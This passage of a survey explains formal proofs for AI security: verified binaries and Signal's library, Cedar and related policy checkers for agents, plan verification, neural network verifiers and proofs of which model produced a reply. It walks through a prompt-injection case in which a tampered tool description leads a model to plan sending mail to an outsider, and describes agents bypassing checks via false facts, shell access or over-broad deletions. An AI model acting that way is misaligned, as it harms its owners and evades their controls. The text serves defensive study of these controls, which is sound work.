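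Zellic and V12 wrote a Lean model of single-threaded x86 programs on Linux, then proved a security property of a complete program, from the moment Linux starts it to the moment it exits. In every run that reaches the program's own code, the program ends in a specified way. The theorem allows it to crash or get stuck during start-up, but limits what it may do in that case, such as what it may print. The assumptions are narrow:

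- The processor matches the one in the developers' test machine.
- Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory.
- Nothing outside the program interferes with it.
- Nobody has changed glibc's optional settings.

This is one demonstration, compared with 239 entry points on RISC-V, but it shows that the method is not limited to unusually simple processors. The program was statically linked, so loading glibc separately, as most computers do, has yet to be modelled.

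### AlphaProof Code and Signal

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents for verifying software. DeepMind used it on libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. It aimed to prove more than that the code doesn't crash, because an encryption library can run without crashing and still leak its users' secrets.

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describe the stages:

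1. The researchers decided what to cover and wrote instructions for different kinds of agents, such as specification writers and proof workers.
2. Agents wrote Lean definitions of the instructions of AArch64, the 64-bit ARM processor design, and of memory, system calls and Linux processes.
3. People and AI models turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. The Lean code for the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol came to just over 1.2 million lines.
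4. Agents based on Gemini 4 Carbon wrote another 5.3 million lines to connect the compiled library, instruction by instruction, to those definitions.
5. Agents audited the result and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to look at again.

The whole process took four weeks. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation sped it up, and that Google has not disclosed the cost.

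People mainly had to review what the proofs rest on. Libnanews' *Signal* puts this trusted part at about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description. That is only 0.4% of the 6.5 million lines, but it is still about 26 times as long as the statement that Dalal's team found laborious to review.

The theorems cover two parts of the protocol. The first, PQXDH, lets two people agree on a secret key even if one of them is offline. The second, the Triple Ratchet, keeps changing the keys during a conversation. In the simplest kind of ratchet, a one-way function $H$ produces each key from the one before:

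$$k_{n+1} = H(k_n)$$

Someone who steals $k_5$ can't work backwards to $k_4$, so earlier messages stay private. But the thief can calculate $k_6$ and every later key. Signal therefore also mixes in new secrets that the two devices exchange during the conversation, which prevent the thief from calculating the keys that follow unless the thief still has access to a device. DeepMind proved properties about the protection of both earlier and later messages, along with confidentiality and authentication.

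These theorems depend on assumptions about the basic cryptographic functions. The proof represents each function by a contract, which specifies how the function should behave, and assumes without proof that the function meets it. The proof could therefore miss an error like the wrong constant in the specification of ML-KEM. Some assumptions are about mathematics instead of code. For example, PQXDH protects the confidentiality of messages against quantum computers, but its authentication still depends on a problem believed to be hard only for ordinary computers.

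DeepMind also tested its specifications by putting two already fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the library. In both cases the agents proved that the altered version was insecure. A proof of insecurity is stronger evidence than a failure to prove security, which might only mean that the agents gave up too soon. This is a good check, but it covers only two bugs. The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the current version.

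The three projects compare as follows.

| | Anthropic and Theorem | Zellic and V12 | AlphaProof Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor model | RISC-V | One particular x86 processor | AArch64 |
| Proof assistant | Rocq | Lean | Lean |
| Software | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | A demonstration program with glibc | Signal's encryption library |
| Property | Normal exit for every input under 64 MB | A specified ending for every run that gets past start-up | Confidentiality, authentication and protection after some compromises |
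| Source of the specification | Existing fuzz tests | Written for the project | Written for the project, with expert review |

The theorem is about libsignal compiled for Linux on AArch64, with a small amount of added code to run it. This is closer to everyday use than RISC-V, because phones have ARM processors. But iPhones don't run Linux, and on every phone the Signal app surrounds the library with code that the proof doesn't cover. The researchers' view, as reported by ETV Bharat, that the proof goes down to the exact code running on devices therefore goes too far. Anthropic's claim is about a simpler property on a less common processor, but it comes with conditions that a reader can check one by one.

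### What an AI system gains

AI agents constantly open files made by strangers, such as images, archives and web pages. If a decoder can write outside its buffer, an attacker may be able to use a malicious file to take over the computer, however well the AI model behaves. A proof like Anthropic's rules out such writes for the entry points and versions it covers. Verified encryption makes it harder for an outsider to read or forge messages between an agent and its owner.

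The conditions matter more for an AI company's servers than for a test machine, because servers usually run many threads at once, while the Anthropic and Zellic models include only one thread. A library that is safe in one thread can fail when two threads change the same data.

The real operating system also has to behave like the model. Anthropic's bug search found a new flaw in the Linux eBPF verifier, which is supposed to check that small programs are safe before they run inside the kernel. A program that got past it might change the memory of a verified program from outside, which the theorems assume can't happen. The search also found a flaw in the update process of Caliptra, a component that checks a chip's firmware before the chip runs it. According to Help Net Security, the flaw could have led Caliptra itself to run unverified firmware. People have verified the core of an operating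 system too, in seL4, but the three projects all model Linux without verifying it.

A hardware fault can break any of these guarantees. The spending gate stores a total of 80 in binary as 1010000. If a fault flips the first digit, the total becomes 16, and the gate will allow another 84 of spending even though its code is correct. Such faults occur by accident, and attackers can sometimes cause them by repeatedly reading the same part of memory. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flipped digits, but a proof about the program can't show that the memory works.

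A model of registers and memory normally has no clock, so a fast program and a slow one are the same in the model if they give the same answers. If a program compares a password with the correct one and stops at the first wrong letter, an attacker who measures the delay can find the password one letter at a time. To rule this out, the model has to include something about time, such as a record of which instructions and memory addresses the program uses, and the theorem has to state that this record doesn't depend on the secret.

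Large AI models do most of their calculations on graphics processors and other specialized chips, which carry out thousands of operations in parallel. The processor models used in these theorems also don't describe those chips. The theorems can cover the programs that send data to the chips and receive the results, but not the calculation in between.

These proofs also do not cover what the AI system does with data that arrives intact. A verified parser can read an XML file without error and pass on a sentence that leads an agent to make a payment its owner did not want.

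## Proofs about what an AI agent is permitted to do

An AI agent acts through tools. The language model writes a request, such as one to refund $40, and ordinary software carries it out. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor and putting controls between the model and its tools, because models don't reliably distinguish commands from text they happen to read.

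Nobody knows how to prove that a language model will never request a forbidden payment, because the model is an enormous function and its input can be any text. But a program that checks the model's requests can be small, and a theorem about it can cover every possible request, as with the spending gate. The theorem still holds if the owner installs a more capable model or an attacker takes control of the current one. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) uses Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier, to prove a policy of this kind for every action a model could request.

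In one of the two main designs, a policy engine is proved correct once and then decides each request as it comes. In the other, the agent submits a plan with a proof that the plan obeys the policy, and a checker approves the plan before anything runs.

### Cedar, a policy engine with proofs

A policy in Cedar, AWS's authorization language, permits or forbids an action under stated conditions. These two, adapted from AWS's examples, are for a customer-service agent:

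```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.refundAmount < 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
       < context.system.now };
```

The permit policy covers refunds below $500, and the forbid policy blocks refunds more than 90 days after the order. Cedar's authorizer allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does.

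Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, wrote a model of the authorizer in Lean and proved several properties of it:

- If any forbid policy applies, the authorizer denies the request.
- If no permit policy applies, the authorizer denies the request.
- The order of the policies makes no difference.
- The authorizer always reaches a decision.

An authorizer that refused everything, like Freer and Subramanian's toy function, would have all four properties. But the Lean model's decision rule is only a few lines long, so a reviewer can see that it sometimes returns "allow".

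Most of the proof concerns the validator, which checks policies for mistakes such as misspelt names. Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error when it runs, so a forbid policy with a misspelt name might block nothing. Disselkoen and colleagues found three bugs in the validator while trying to prove that the policies it accepts never cause a type error, and a fourth while proving that the validator always finishes. Random testing had missed the fourth because hardly any inputs trigger it. *Cedar* (2024) adds that just writing the formal specification had exposed other bugs.

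The Lean model has 1,673 lines and the proofs have 5,714. The Rust code that runs in production has 15,693 lines and is not verified. By 2024, random tests, including comparisons with the Lean model, had found 21 more bugs, but they missed an error in the Rust version of `in`. This operation checks whether someone belongs to a group, so an error in it could give the wrong person access.

*Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how AWS narrowed this gap for another authorization engine. The developers wrote a new engine in Dafny, translated it automatically into readable Java, and compared it against $10^{15}$ samples from production.

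### Checking the policies

A correct engine will still enforce a bad policy. This matters more when a language model drafts the policies. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March a Cedar-based service for agents that includes this feature. The service analyses the drafts for logical errors. For example, a policy that permits refunds for customers whose tier is both gold and platinum permits no refunds, and its author probably meant "or".

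The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a discount applies to orders of at least 50 items, except limited editions. Someone then changes the exception so that it applies only to limited editions in quantities above 200. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old policy would have refused, even though the extra condition looks like a restriction.

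The analysis finds such cases by translating both policies into a formula and using a solver to search for a request that only one of them allows. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, proved in Lean that if the solver is correct, any request it finds is a real counterexample, and if it finds none, none exists. The proofs exposed subtle bugs in the translation. They took 505 hours, compared with 158 for the programs they verify, but Torlak could then write and verify five analyses in one working day. The solver remains in the trusted base, and the production version is again a Rust program that AWS tests against the Lean one.

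People still have to judge whether a policy is the one they want. In AWS Greenlight, a newer service, a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures and the agent's past activity. Before approving a proposed rule, people can see which recorded calls it would have blocked, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* reports AWS's caveat that the proof holds only for the policies and the system the customer specified.

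### Plans checked before they run

In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer proposes that an agent's model write its whole plan in a restricted language and that a verifier check the plan before any tool runs. The proposal is based on a check that Java has long performed. A Java program arrives as bytecode, a list of instructions for a simplified machine, and a verifier examines it before it runs to confirm, for instance, that no instruction uses a number where it needs an object. As with proof-carrying code, the user doesn't have to trust whoever produced the program.

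Suppose a user asks for a summary of her email. An attacker has tampered with the description of the email tool, which now tells the model to send a copy to an outside auditor. The model obeys and writes this plan:

```
mails   := fetch_mail()
summary := summarize(mails)
send_email(to: outside_auditor, body: summary)
return summary
```

The policy is that nothing derived from the mailbox may go to an address outside the company. The checker goes through the plan and labels the data:

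| Step | What the checker works out |
|---|---|
| `fetch_mail` | The policy labels the result of this tool private, so `mails` is private. |
| `summarize` | The input is private, so `summary` is private too. |
| `send_email` | The body is private and the address is outside the company, so the plan breaks the policy. |

The checker rejects the plan before the agent has fetched any emails. Without the `send_email` line, the plan would pass. The checker treats everything computed from private data as private, whether or not it is sensitive, so it would also reject a harmless message that gave only the number of emails.

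Writing the plan first also protects against instructions hidden in the emails. The plan is fixed before the agent reads the emails, so hidden instructions can't add a step to it. They could still mislead the model that writes the summary.

A plan can leak information without copying any private data. If it sends "hello" to an outside address only when an email mentions a merger, the recipient learns about the merger. *SPA* (2026) handles this by also accounting for the label of the condition that decides whether a step runs. Other facts can't be known in advance, such as an address that the agent will look up later. Meijer compares this to a position in a Java array, which the bytecode verifier can't determine in advance, so the program has to check it while running.

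In this example, the checker constructs the argument itself, and Meijer suggests using existing analysis tools for this. *Soteria* (2026) does something similar with Dafny, which checks that every tool call has acceptable inputs, that the plan can't get stuck and that every possible run obeys the policy. But many agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the last one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls this the dominant approach in realistic deployments and notes that analysis in advance can't cover it.

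One solution is to track the labels while the agent runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves in Lean that this protects private data in every program written in a small language for agents, including programs where the agent writes and runs its own code. The proof doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes.

Another solution is to require a proof for each tool call. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, illustrate this with a family that hires a travel agency's agent. The contract limits spending to €2,000, requires hotels to have a rating of at least 7, and allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate. If the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has a rating of 5, the booking is blocked because the agent can't prove that 5 is at least 7. The checking program generates the statement to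 be proved from the contract, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. If an email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, that is blocked too, because the agent can't prove that the recipient is the consulate. This works even though the checker can't recognize the email as an attack.

### McCann's proofs about AI workflows

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) proves theorems in Rocq about Mashin, a system for running AI workflows. A workflow can act only by issuing directives, such as "call this language model" or "send this web request". An interpreter makes four checks before carrying out each directive. If a check fails, the interpreter enters an endless loop and performs no action.

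McCann's central definition is a safety predicate that covers every possible run of a program, including runs that never end. It works like a flag that is off at the start. A check turns the flag on, and an outside action is safe only if the flag is on. McCann proves that a program that acts without any earlier check is unsafe, and that every workflow is safe when the interpreter runs it.

The predicate is weaker than it sounds. Any check turns the flag on, even one that fails, and nothing turns it off again. A program that made one check, ignored the result and then took any action at all would count as safe. Mashin's interpreter is stricter. McCann's separate theorem about a more detailed specification of the interpreter is closer to what an owner would want to know, because it shows that a denied directive causes no outside action.

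The main results have different kinds of proof.

| Result | In plain words | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Every workflow satisfies the predicate when the interpreter runs it. | Rocq |
| Invariance | This includes workflows that supervise other workflows, at any depth. | Rocq |
| Sufficiency | Mashin's basic operations are enough for any computation a computer can do. | Rocq |
| Normal form | One can rewrite every workflow as alternating steps of computation and action. | On paper |
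| Necessity | Some part of the system has to remain a black box to the rest. | On paper |

The argument that a system needs a language model relies on a theorem that no program can decide every question about what other programs compute. But a language model is also a program, as McCann acknowledges, so it can't decide all those questions either. The argument therefore gives little reason to think that a language model is necessary.

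The Rocq files contain 454 theorems and no placeholders. As with Cedar, tests check whether the running system matches the specification. McCann compared their decisions on more than 70,000 random inputs. On the 188th, Mashin refused a command it should have allowed, because two components used different names for the same permission.

### Actions that bypass the check

Every theorem in this area depends on all of the agent's effects passing through the checked interface. McCann lists this as an assumption, and AWS notes that its enforcement applies to tool traffic routed through its gateway. If an agent has a payment tool with a verified gate and also a command line with internet access, it may be able to make a payment through the bank's website, even though the theorem about the gate is still true.

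Designers therefore try to close every other route. Greenlight blocks all tools and network destinations that the owner hasn't allowed. Ciliberto and colleagues run the agent in a sandbox that holds the passport. The agent can ask the sandbox to deliver it but never receives the contents. The sandbox then becomes part of the trusted base. General-purpose tools are hard to fit into such a scheme, because a single shell command can do almost anything. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that comes with a Lean proof and blocks tools whose effects it can't model.

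The checker also needs accurate facts. In AWS's refund example, the order date is part of the agent's request, so an agent could get past the 90-day rule by giving a recent date for an old order, unless the refund tool looked up the real date. LeanGuard avoids this by taking such facts from the company's database, so an agent can't satisfy a rule just by claiming that the customer has agreed.

### Harm from permitted steps

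The other condition is that the policy covers the harm the company wants to prevent. Suppose an attacker persuades the customer-service agent to issue ten refunds of $499 for recent orders. Each is below $500, so Cedar correctly allows all ten, and the company loses $4,990. The theorems about Cedar are still true, but the policy limits only the size of each refund, while the company wanted to limit its total loss. As *Agenra* (2026) points out, a monitor can't enforce a rule that is missing from the policy.

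One solution is to let rules refer to the past. LeanGuard's rules can require the agent to look up an order before changing it, or to change each order no more than once. Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that, for every possible history, the guard's decisions agree with a separate mathematical definition of the rules.

They also measured the guard's effect on five language models in simulated customer-service conversations. Without the guard, the models carried out at least 33 tool calls that the Lean policy forbids. With it they carried out none, but the share of tasks they completed fell from 72.7% to 68.9%, or to 70.9% when refusals came with an explanation. A language-model judge found breaches of the original English policy in 5.6% of conversations with the guard and 9.7% without it. These figures are approximate because the judge makes mistakes. Some breaches are expected even with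 the guard, because the Lean policy covers only the rules that a check on tool calls can enforce.

In a separate test with deliberate attacks, the guard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents had permission only to read data, so the guard blocked legitimate changes along with malicious ones.

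Ciliberto and colleagues prefer to state the result that must hold instead of listing the permitted actions. For example, a contract can set a total budget and require the agent to prove that each payment, including fees, stays within it, so the agent gains nothing by splitting a payment into ten parts. They also give the example of a self-driving car, where it is easy to say that the car must not crash but very hard to list every situation in which braking or accelerating would cause a crash. Stating the result makes the policy simpler, but the proofs then depend on a model of what each action does, and for a car that model has to include the road and the other drivers.

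Even a specification of results can be incomplete. In Meijer's example, a user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the specification requires that neither file exist afterwards. The agent satisfies it by deleting every text file. Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, a statement of what must stay the same. Meijer adds one to the deletion tool, requiring that files that don't match the requested pattern remain. The bad plan still satisfies the specification, so the plan's specification must also require that all other files remain. The check then rejects the bad plan and accepts one that deletes the two files one by one.

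Frame conditions protect files that nobody thought to mention, but they don't help with requirements that can't be written as a formula, such as that a hotel should suit a family. For these, Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties agree on a language model and a prompt, and the contract treats the model's rating as the truth. The proof then guarantees that the agent books only hotels with a rating of at least 7, but not that the ratings are accurate.

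## Proofs about a neural network and its replies

A permission check treats the AI model behind it as a black box. Researchers have also tried to prove theorems about the network itself.

### Every input in a region

Take a network that labels pictures. It computes a score for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. Suppose it gives the picture $x_0$ the label $c$. The network is locally robust at $x_0$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if

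$$f_c(x) > f_j(x)\quad\text{for every other label } j \text{ and every } x \text{ with } \max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the score for label $j$, and each $x_i$ is the brightness of one colour in one pixel. In words, the label stays the same even if someone changes every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number may change by up to two of the usual 256 brightness steps in either direction, there are up to $5^{3072}$ altered pictures, or about $10^{2147}$. As with Dijkstra's multiplier, there are too many cases to test, but a theorem can cover them all.

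The theorem doesn't guarantee that $c$ is the right label, so a network can satisfy it while giving the same wrong label throughout the region. It also covers only one picture and its close neighbours. A photograph of the same stop sign from another angle usually lies far outside the region.

### A network with two hidden units

The following network is small enough to analyse by hand. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are between 0 and 1.

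$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1) \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

A unit such as $h_1$ is active if the expression inside it is positive, and otherwise it outputs 0. How large can $y$ get?

The quickest method tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. Both $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ lie between −1 and 1, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but loose, because $h_1$ reaches 1 only if $x_2 = 0$ and $h_2$ reaches 1 only if $x_2 = 1$, so they cannot both reach 1 at once. The interval method does not account for both units depending on the same $x_2$.

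Bounding each unit by a straight line preserves some of that connection. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, $\max(0, z) \le (z+1)/2$. Applying this to both units gives

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} \;=\; x_1 + \frac12 \;\le\; \frac32$$

This time $x_2$ cancels out. α,β-CROWN, a leading program for such problems, uses linear bounds like these. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), if the bound is inconclusive, the program splits the region into smaller ones and bounds each of them, handling tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor. Splitting our region at $x_1 = 1/2$ lowers the bound from 3/2 to 4/3, and narrower strips bring it closer to 1.

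One can get the exact answer by splitting the problem into cases according to which units are active. In each case the output is a linear expression, so its maximum is easy to find.

| Active units | Output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0$ | 0 |
| Only $h_1$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | 1, at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ |
| Only $h_2$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | 1, at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ |
| Both | $2x_1 - 1$ | 1, whenever $x_1 = 1$ |

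The true maximum is therefore 1, half of what the interval method gave.

### Why the number of cases grows

Two units give four cases, and $n$ units give up to $2^n$. ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has 300 units per network, so each network could have about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases. Solvers avoid most of them because they don't need to split a unit if the bounds show that it is always active or always inactive in a region.

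No known method can quickly check, for every network, whether it can reach a given output. One benchmark shows why by translating logical formulas, whose variables can be true or false, into networks. Each network can reach a certain output exactly when some choice of values makes its formula true. A method that was fast for all networks would therefore also be fast for all these formulas, and whether such a method exists is the unsolved P versus NP problem.

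### Certificates that a checker can verify

When a property fails, a solver can return a counterexample that anyone can run the network on, but if it reports that no counterexample exists, the user has to trust the whole search. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a mature solver as a complex library that would be nearly infeasible to verify directly. The solver can instead return a certificate with its answer, as with Lean's `bv_decide` tactic.

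*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form of such a certificate as a tree in which each branching point is a case split and each end point has a list of non-negative multipliers. To prove that $y$ never reaches 1.2, for example, we assume in each case that it does, then multiply some known inequalities by the listed multipliers and add them up to get a contradiction.

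| Active units | Inequalities and multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 \ge 1.2$ (×1) | $0 \ge 1.2$ |
| Only $h_1$ | $x_1 - x_2 \ge 1.2$ (×1), $1 \ge x_1$ (×1), $x_2 \ge 0$ (×1) | $1 \ge 1.2$ |
| Only $h_2$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 1 \ge 1.2$ (×1), $1 \ge x_1$ (×1), $1 \ge x_2$ (×1) | $1 \ge 1.2$ |
| Both | $2x_1 - 1 \ge 1.2$ (×1), $1 \ge x_1$ (×2) | $1 \ge 1.2$ |

Every sum is false, so the assumption was false in every case. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The solver may have to search for a long time to find them, but the checker only has to multiply, add, and confirm that the tree covers all the cases. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check one list of multipliers grows in proportion to the size of the inequalities and the fractions in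 the list.

The checker can be unreliable. Marabou was the first solver of its kind to produce these trees, but its built-in checker is a C++ program that rounds its calculations, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. Researchers later built a checker for Marabou's trees and proved it correct. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing the multipliers as exact fractions, which removes the rounding. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver whose proofs use a standard format, so an independent checker can read them. The solver produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases.

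Certificates don't reduce the number of cases. The tree grows with every split, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that its size could be exponential in the number of units.

### What solvers could handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of thirteen tools on 3,373 problems in the competition's main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, classified the property as holding in 1,982 problems and found a counterexample in 1,182, together 94% of the total. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers had Claude Code write it over two months, and the organizers recorded no wrong answers from it.

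The organizers recorded one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, the tool in fourth place. There may have been more, because usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. If a solver wrongly reports that a property holds, the error is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. One benchmark therefore contains hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with the usual search methods. The organizers hope to require certificates eventually, but in 2026 they still accepted a solver's answer that a property holds without one.

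The networks varied enormously in size.

| Network | Parameters | What the solver had to show |
|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP, a sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence get the same classification |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | The advice to the pilot obeys given rules |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Robustness to changes of one brightness step |
| Networks for pictures in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | Robustness to small changes |
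| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Robustness to changes in anything from one pixel to the whole picture |

VGG16 was the largest network, with 18 problems. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, though, because a problem in which only one pixel can change has a very small region of inputs to cover.

The transformers are more relevant to modern AI because language models have the same basic design. But these transformers had only two or three layers, and α,β-CROWN's developers had simplified them to make verification easier. The transformers labelled only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, has about 400 billion parameters, more than five million times as many as they had.

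SafeNLP's classifiers sort sentences, deciding for example whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, a question a chatbot may have to answer truthfully. A separate language model first turns the sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark's creators generated rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contained the numbers for all of them. The solver then had to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

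Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces their accuracy. A network trained to withstand changes of two brightness steps labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the label robust for 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained to withstand eight steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

### Networks defined in Lean

A solver usually examines a copy of the network, which developers export to another format after training the original in a framework such as PyTorch. An export error, for instance in how the network treats the edges of a picture, can make the copy compute a different function, so a correct proof about the copy may not hold for the original.

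George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, avoid this by defining networks in Lean, with the dimensions of every array in its type. The same definition then serves for running the network and for proving things about it. Outside solvers can still do the searching, and a Lean program checks the certificates they produce. The theorems about such a checker have the form

$$\mathrm{checkCert}(G, \Phi, C) = \mathrm{true} \;\Rightarrow\; \Phi(\llbracket G \rrbracket)$$

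This means that if the checker accepts certificate $C$ for network $G$, then property $\Phi$ holds of the function that $G$ computes.

The networks in the experiments were small. On 30 robustness problems about handwritten digits, interval bounds calculated in Lean settled none and linear bounds settled 6. An outside solver settled 13, but George and colleagues don't count its results as trusted until Lean has replayed them. They describe the 6 as verified in Lean, but this verification is weaker than that of the theorems about the spending gate, because the calculation used Lean's fast floating-point numbers. The kernel can't check that arithmetic, so the result depends on compiled code.

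In another experiment, a classifier for tiny pictures of digits got 349 of 360 right, and the checker certified 318 as robust with $\varepsilon = 0.02$. This classifier has no hidden units, so there are no cases to split. The most that anyone can shift the gap between two scores is

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_{c,i} - w_{j,i}|$$

where $w_{c,i}$ is the weight of input $i$ in the score for label $c$. The checker took about 0.03 milliseconds per picture.

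### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most solvers prove properties of a network that calculates with real numbers. The running network uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. With 32-bit floating-point numbers,

$$(10^8 + 1) - 10^8 = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1$$

In the first calculation, $10^8 + 1$ needs too many digits, so it rounds back to $10^8$. The order of the operations therefore changes the result, and a graphics processor may add numbers in whatever order is fastest.

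Someone could build a sum like this into a network as a switch that is off on one computer but active on another. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) constructed networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. They also proved that a verifier can give correct bounds for the exact output and still be wrong about the deployed network's output. They argue that verifying the deployed network takes much more computation.

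Their networks were malicious, but in an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter mainly when two scores are nearly equal. The competition still needs a rule for these cases, so its organizers run every counterexample on one fixed version of standard software. If the output breaks the property only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, they still give full points to the solver that submitted the counterexample, but they don't penalize another solver for reporting that the property holds.

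A theorem can also account for rounding. George and colleagues define 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit in Lean, so they can prove theorems about the rounded results. Running this definition for one stage in refining a small controller took about 1,212 seconds in Lean, roughly 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 or so seconds the stage took in PyTorch. Applying these proofs to a particular graphics processor still requires assuming that it follows the definition.

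### Understanding a transformer to shorten the proof

The methods so far don't use an understanding of how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues asked whether such an understanding makes proofs shorter. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

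The simplest proof runs the model on every possible list and counts the correct answers. In slides for a talk at the Topos Institute (2024), this method gives an accuracy of 99.73% for lists of four numbers. The method soon becomes impractical as the lists get longer. If each entry can be one of 64 numbers, there are about 16.8 million lists of four, and each additional entry multiplies that total by 64.

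A shorter proof follows the way the model works. The model pays more attention to larger numbers and then copies the number it is attending to. One can therefore check how much more attention a larger number gets than a smaller one, check how reliably the model copies, and calculate the worst case for the two steps combined. This means checking combinations of about three numbers instead of whole lists. With 64 possible numbers, there are 262,144 combinations of three.

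Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that a more faithful understanding led to tighter bounds.

The main obstacle was noise in the model's weights. The explanation "attend to larger numbers and copy" accounts for most of what the weights do, but the remainder has no recognizable pattern. Suppose the remainder adds 100 errors to a score, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. A proof that avoids examining each error has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total of 1. This happens at every step of the calculation, and the allowances compound until the guarantee is of little use.

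A sceptic could read the paper as roughly a negative result. Even for a toy task, the computation needed for the proof grew almost as fast as the cube of the model's size, which would be impractical for a leading language model. The proofs were also numerical arguments in PyTorch, and nobody had put them into Lean or Rocq. Gross and colleagues present the work more hopefully, as a prototype that links the length of a proof to how well people understand the model, and they name noise as a key challenge.

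Both readings fit the results, because they concern different goals. Nobody has shown that the method could give a guarantee for a large model. It does test explanations strictly, because one that omits something important can't support a proof that is both short and tight. The talk then applies the approach to networks that do modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, and to sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a model's internal activity into recognizable parts.

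### Proving which model wrote a reply

Nobody can yet prove what a model with 400 billion parameters would do across a whole region of prompts. Anthropic's FlashProve, released on 2 November 2026, lets a provider prove what such a model calculated for one prompt.

People who use a model over the internet can't see which model answers them. The provider might substitute a cheaper one, or an intruder might alter the text. FlashProve lets the provider rule this out in three steps:

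1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights. This is a kind of fingerprint, which the provider can't later match to different weights.
2. For each reply, the provider generates a proof that the committed weights turn this prompt into this reply.
3. The user checks the proof against the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply, without seeing the weights or needing a graphics processor.

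The proof is far shorter than the calculation it vouches for. *Sable* (2026), which presents a similar system, describes how FlashProve works. It replaces the model with a version that uses only integers. It then encodes numbers from the calculation with the same kind of polynomial code as the FRI protocol, and stores them in a hash tree so that the provider can't change them later. The method depends on the fact that two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree on at most $d$ inputs. If $d$ is a million and there are about $2^{64}$ possible inputs, then a check at one random input misses a difference with probability at most

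$$\frac{10^6}{2^{64}} \approx 5 \times 10^{-14}$$

The verifier can therefore check a calculation at random points instead of repeating it.

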